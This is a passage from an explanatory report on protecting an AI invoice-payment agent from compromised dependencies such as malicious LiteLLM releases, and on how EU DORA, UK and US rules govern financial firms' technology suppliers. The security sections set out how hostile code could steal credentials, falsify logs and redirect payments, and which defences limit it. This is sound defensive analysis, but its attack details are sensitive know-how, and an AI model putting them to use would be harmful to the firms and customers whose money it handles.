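If somebody has changed the supplier's record, the phone will show the wrong account, so it should also show when the record last changed. An approver who opens the invoice page on the same phone loses some of the protection, because an attacker who controls the phone controls both displays. Approvers also start to press yes out of habit.

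The agencies' guidance would have the company approve far more. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, rules out automatic payments. The company could comply by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person release each one. At a minute per invoice, 30 invoices would take half an hour a day, which is little time to spend on removing the risk of losing €150,000 over a weekend. But somebody who approves 30 routine payments every day may stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for the first payment to a supplier, for any payment after a supplier's account changes and for unusually large amounts.

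### Logs held elsewhere

Hostile code in the agent can delete the agent's log, so the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. The payment service, the database and the gateway can each record what the agent requested and send their records to a separate cloud account, where they can add entries but not change old ones. These records are also better evidence than the agent's own log, where hostile code could have written false entries.

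Logs can expose sensitive data. On 18 March 2026, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy incoming request headers into its spending logs and into traces, which are detailed records of each request. The headers could contain working keys in plain text, which anyone with access to the log system could read. LiteLLM did not know how long this had gone on. The payments company should remove keys and account numbers before its services write a log entry. Somebody also has to read the logs, because otherwise they are useful only after a loss.

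### A second model provider

A second provider lets the agent continue when the first one fails or suspends the company's account. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

If both providers run in the same cloud region, and that region causes 0.2 percentage points of each provider's 0.5% downtime, both are down together at least 0.2% of the time. That is about 17.6 hours a year, roughly 80 times as much as if their outages were independent. These rates are illustrative. The payments company may not be able to find out which region its providers use.

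If an agent reaches both model providers through a shared gateway and the gateway fails, the agent cannot reach either provider. An attacker who takes over the gateway can copy both keys and alter both models' answers. An independent fallback needs its own route to the second provider, even if the providers sign their answers or the gateway runs in attested hardware.

The second provider also receives invoices, so they can leak from one more company. The company running the agent has to test both models on its invoices, since an attacker who can disable the better model can force the agent to use the other. Unit 42 recommends choosing a single AI supplier, because a company can then enforce the same security rules everywhere. That advice is better suited to a company whose staff use many AI tools than to one running an agent that makes one kind of request.

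The payments company's simplest fallback is to have a person pay urgent invoices by hand. This costs nothing until the provider fails, and it doesn't use the agent's gateway. Someone should practise it once or twice a year.

### Recovery in order

When the company suspects that a dependency is compromised, it should first isolate the agent by switching off automatic payments in the payment service and disconnecting the agent and the build machine from the network. It should keep a copy of both for investigators. If the bank credential may have leaked, the company should call the bank immediately.

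The company then finds out which versions it installed and when. Lock files, software bills of materials and build logs show this. The logs matter most because a newer container may already have replaced the infected one. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had verified and shared scripts contributed by users that search GitHub and GitLab pipelines for the malicious versions. Companies that used Kubernetes also had to look for new containers with broad privileges. Trend Micro advises searching the kube-system namespace for names that begin with "node-setup-".

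The company revokes the exposed credentials before cleaning the affected systems, because cleaning can take days and the stolen copies work until they are revoked. It should then confirm that the system rejects each old credential. This test would have revealed LiteLLM's forgotten master key.

It isn't safe to issue new credentials until the machines are clean. In another break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruder had modified a company's copy of RAGFlow, a document-search program, so that it copied provider keys whenever a user entered new ones. The modification could survive a restart. Replacing the keys on that machine would have given the intruder the new ones, so the payments agent has to stay offline from the time its old keys are revoked until the machines are rebuilt.

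Rebuilding is safer than deleting the malware. At the LiteLLM gateway, the intruder had added a login key to a service account and given hostile programs the names of ordinary system services. Staff who removed the original malware might have missed both. The company should rebuild the agent and the build machine from copies that predate the attack, and create the new credentials on a computer that the malware never reached. In March, Dholakia and Jaff told users that the security company Veria Labs had reviewed the 20 previous LiteLLM releases, and that those releases showed no sign of compromise. Some of them later turned out to have the SQL injection flaw, so the rebuild should include security fixes.

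Finally, the company checks all payments made since the earliest possible infection. As well as checking amounts and invoice numbers, staff compare the account number of each payment on the bank statement with a supplier list from before the attack. They ask the bank to recall any false payment, warn suppliers about refund requests and check the approved list for changes. The company can then restart the agent with a lower cap, perhaps €10,000 a day for the first week.

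### Three cases against the new design

Suppose the agent's build installs LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March. The malware runs in the agent as before, but there is no bank credential to copy, the database credential expires within 15 minutes and the firewall blocks the connection to models.litellm.cloud. The malware cannot reach the payment service by spreading through the agent's Kubernetes cluster, because the service is in another cloud account. The company still loses working time when the malware crashes the machine. If the build machine has unrestricted internet access, the malware also steals the credential for uploading containers. The attacker could use it to replace the agent with a hostile copy, which could send approved suppliers up to €50,000 a day.

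In October, the malicious release reaches the company's gateway through the main-stable image. The gateway needs the real provider keys, so the malware can copy them wherever the company stores them. If the gateway's firewall permits connections only to the model provider and the company's own systems, the malware cannot send the keys to litellm.dev or download more code. Without that firewall, a €100 daily spending limit at the provider keeps the bill for stolen access small, but the intruder can read the invoices, which contain no account numbers. The intruder can also change a genuine €940 payment to €9,400. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so the service pays it, subject to the daily cap, unless it has a purchase order to check the amount against.

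In an attack like the one on Bybit, the attacker compromises the software firm that supplies the approval page and alters the page. The altered page can no longer redirect the €60,000, because it does not send the order and the approver confirms the account and amount on her phone. The attacker could instead target whoever writes the payment service, which now holds the position Safe held at Bybit. A hostile version of the service could send all €2 million to the account ending in 9062. If the bank enforces the payee list and a daily limit of €50,000 on payments that nobody has approved in its app, the hostile version could send at most €50,000 a day without approval, and only to approved suppliers.

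## What financial regulators require

Unlike the payments company, an EU bank cannot decide entirely for itself which of these protections are worth the cost. Since January 2025 it has had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on how financial firms manage their technology and its suppliers. Under the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law site, the bank remains fully responsible for these duties even when it buys the technology from a supplier.

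Suppose an EU bank runs the payments agent to pay invoices for its business customers. DORA's strictest rules apply only to services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. Paying customers' invoices almost certainly qualifies, though paying the bank's own electricity bill might not.

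### DORA's duties, layer by layer

A bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical functions. Its supervisor can ask to see the register at any time. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the rules for the register's standard templates. In one template, the bank lists subcontractors and ranks each by its distance from the bank. If the bank buys from a gateway company that passes requests to a model provider, and the model provider rents its computers from a cloud company, the gateway company has rank 1, the model provider rank 2 and the cloud company rank 3.

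A bank's contract with each supplier must be a single written document with a complete description of the service, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*. It must also say where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help the bank during an incident. For critical functions, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide a transition period if the contract ends. A model provider's standard online terms usually don't include all of this, so the bank has to negotiate additional terms.

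The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service. Delegated Regulation 2025/532, a more detailed standard under DORA, requires the supplier to tell the bank about important changes of subcontractor in advance, so that the bank can object. But these rules concern subcontractors that support the service itself, so they would probably not have covered Mixpanel, which had no part in answering requests to OpenAI's models.

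The bank also needs an exit plan that lets it leave each supplier of a critical service without disrupting its business. It must test its critical systems at least once a year. Supervisors select some banks that must also undergo a harder test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on the live systems. Suppliers may have to take part, and several banks can test a shared supplier together.

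| Duty | Free library | Gateway bought as a service | Model provider | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No entry, because there is no contract | Entry | Entry, or listed as the gateway's subcontractor | Entry |
| Contract terms | Only a licence | Audit rights and help with incidents | The same, usually by negotiation | The same |
| Subcontractors | None in the legal sense, but often many transitive dependencies | Model providers and further gateways | Cloud companies that run the model | Data-centre operators |
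| Exit plan | Not required, but the bank can keep a clean copy | Connect directly to the provider | Switch to a second model tested on the same invoices | Move to another cloud or the bank's own computers |
| Testing | Scan and review the code before use | Test whether an outsider can become an administrator | Test what the agent does with a false tool call | Test whether a stolen role opens the secrets store |

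### The library without a contract

A bank that downloads LiteLLM for free accepts an open-source licence, which lets it use the code and normally disclaims all liability. The maintainers have not agreed to be audited and have no duty to tell the bank about an attack. The register therefore omits the library, whose March release could have copied every credential in the agent, but includes a subscription to a video-conferencing service, which could do far less harm.

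If the bank runs its own gateway using LiteLLM's free code, the gateway is missing from the register for the same reason. If the bank pays for LiteLLM's enterprise version, it has a contract with a supplier, so the register has an entry for it.

DORA still applies to a free library as software that the bank runs. The bank must list its software and hardware and map how they depend on one another. It must also record, test, approve and verify every change to its systems. A lock file with reviewed updates fits that rule well, but a build that installs the newest LiteLLM each morning is hard to reconcile with it. DORA's list of suitable tests includes "open source analyses" and, where feasible, reviews of source code. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 specifically requires banks to track the open-source libraries in their critical systems, including their versions.

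Together, these rules leave a smaller gap than the register alone would. A bank that follows them can quickly find out whether it installed LiteLLM 1.82.8. But the rules would not have led the bank to the Trivy scanner, because it had no contract that let it inspect LiteLLM's release pipeline.

### A malicious release on a Wednesday

DORA requires a bank to send its supervisor three reports about a major incident, and Delegated Regulation 2025/301 sets the deadlines. The initial notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, and the final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

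The bank classifies an incident by the customers and transactions affected, its duration, the countries involved, any loss of data, the services affected and the cost. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident that affects a critical service is major if an attacker has gained access to the bank's systems that may lead to loss of data. Without such access, the incident must meet at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000. An incident in which malware copies the agent's credentials would therefore almost certainly count as major, even if no money is missing.

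Suppose the bank's security team discovers at 13:00 on a Wednesday that the agent has been running a malicious library release since that morning's build.

| Time | What the bank must establish | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 13:00 | Which builds and machines contain the release, and whether its code ran | Nothing yet, but the 24-hour limit starts |
| Wednesday 16:00 | Which credentials the code could read and which services it affected. The bank classifies the incident as major | Nothing yet, but the four-hour limit starts |
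| Wednesday 20:00 | The basic facts so far, even if incomplete | Initial notification |
| Saturday 20:00 | Customers and payments affected, data stolen and progress of the recovery | Intermediate report, if the first went out at 20:00 on Wednesday |
| One month after the latest intermediate report | The root cause and the actual losses | Final report |

If the bank did not classify the incident until noon on Thursday, it would have only until 13:00, rather than 16:00, to submit the notification. Some smaller firms can move a weekend deadline to the next working day, but banks cannot, so the bank would have to finish the intermediate report on Saturday.

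If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must tell them "without undue delay", though no deadline in hours is set. A customer whose €9,400 payment went to the account ending in 9062 should hear on Wednesday, while the bank may still be able to recall the money.

If 13:00 were only the time of a public warning about the library, the bank would have to check its systems, but the 24 hours would not start until it learned of an incident in them. If a lock file had kept the release out, the bank would have no major incident to report, although it could voluntarily notify the supervisor of the threat.

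The final report may be the hardest to write because the bank cannot make the library's maintainers explain how the attackers got in. The bank can still establish its own part in the incident, for example that its build accepted any new version of the library.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to DORA, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) shows. One amendment would create a single EU entry point for incident reports, so the bank should confirm where to send its reports before it has an incident.

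### Critical suppliers in the EU

On 18 November 2025 the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designated 19 technology suppliers as critical. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

As of 3 December 2026, the list included no specialist model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference the day before expected such companies to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the director of joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. Some model services may already fall under this oversight, because Google Cloud sells Google's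 Gemini models and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds.

The authorities began with the registers that financial firms keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Those registers will not show banks' free use of LiteLLM, however widespread it is.

For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. It cannot fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*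 (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies.

The European Banking Authority also published new guidelines on third-party risk on 18 September 2026. These matter less for the agent because, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains, they concern services other than technology.

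### The UK and the US

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any until July 2026. The first four were the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies that supply cloud services in the UK. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

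None of the nine critical third parties designated by the UK Treasury is a specialist AI model developer. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts that in January a parliamentary committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. By early December, it had done so only for cloud providers.

British regulators can set and enforce rules for a critical supplier, whereas the EU's lead overseer issues recommendations (HM Treasury, 2024). In the UK, these suppliers must also submit a yearly self-assessment, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The UK rules cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own suppliers, as in the EU. The UK and EU agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight.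 The UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight.

The US relies more on supervising banks than on designating their suppliers. In June 2023 the three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance that covers supplier relationships from planning and background checks to monitoring and termination. It applies to business arrangements "by contract or otherwise", which is broader than DORA's register, though a free download probably doesn't count as one. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the agencies can revise it without legislation, so a bank should check for a newer version. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the agencies can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

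A separate US rule gives a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator after it determines that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. If an American bank determined this at 16:00 on the Wednesday, its deadline would be 04:00 on Friday. The rule covers only incidents that materially disrupt the bank's operations or are reasonably likely to. A theft of credentials might not qualify until the thief used them, though it would probably count as a major incident under DORA.

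### Many banks, few suppliers

Regulators oversee these suppliers directly because a failure at one of them could affect many banks at once. The AWS outage of October 2025 was a mild example of such a failure. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed reliance on a small number of suppliers among the main risks. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning about technology suppliers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

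A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that UK financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure does not measure how many of the firms use the same supplier, which determines the shared risk.

Large suppliers can fail, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key shows. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The usual argument for relying on a large supplier is that it may still be safer than anything a bank could run itself. Few banks could repair their own systems as quickly as Microsoft repaired the Entra flaw.

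Third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure alone doesn't show whether suppliers are less reliable than in-house systems, because they fail more often only if they run less than about a third of the financial sector's technology. The European Central Bank attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to third parties, and found that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents. The evidence for shared risk is therefore stronger for outages than for attacks.

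A bank could be right to choose a shared supplier and its regulator right to worry about it, because the supplier can make each bank safer while making it more likely that many fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 banks each run their own system, with an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. On average two systems fail each year, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in 29,000. If all 100 banks move to one supplier with a 0.5% chance of failure, each bank's risk falls by three quarters, but there is now a one-in-200 chance each year that all of them fail together.

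The European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. These fallbacks help a single bank, but if 100 banks name the same backup model provider in their exit plans, that provider may not have enough capacity when they all switch at once. Supervisors can find this risk, which isn't visible in any single bank's plan, by comparing the plans.
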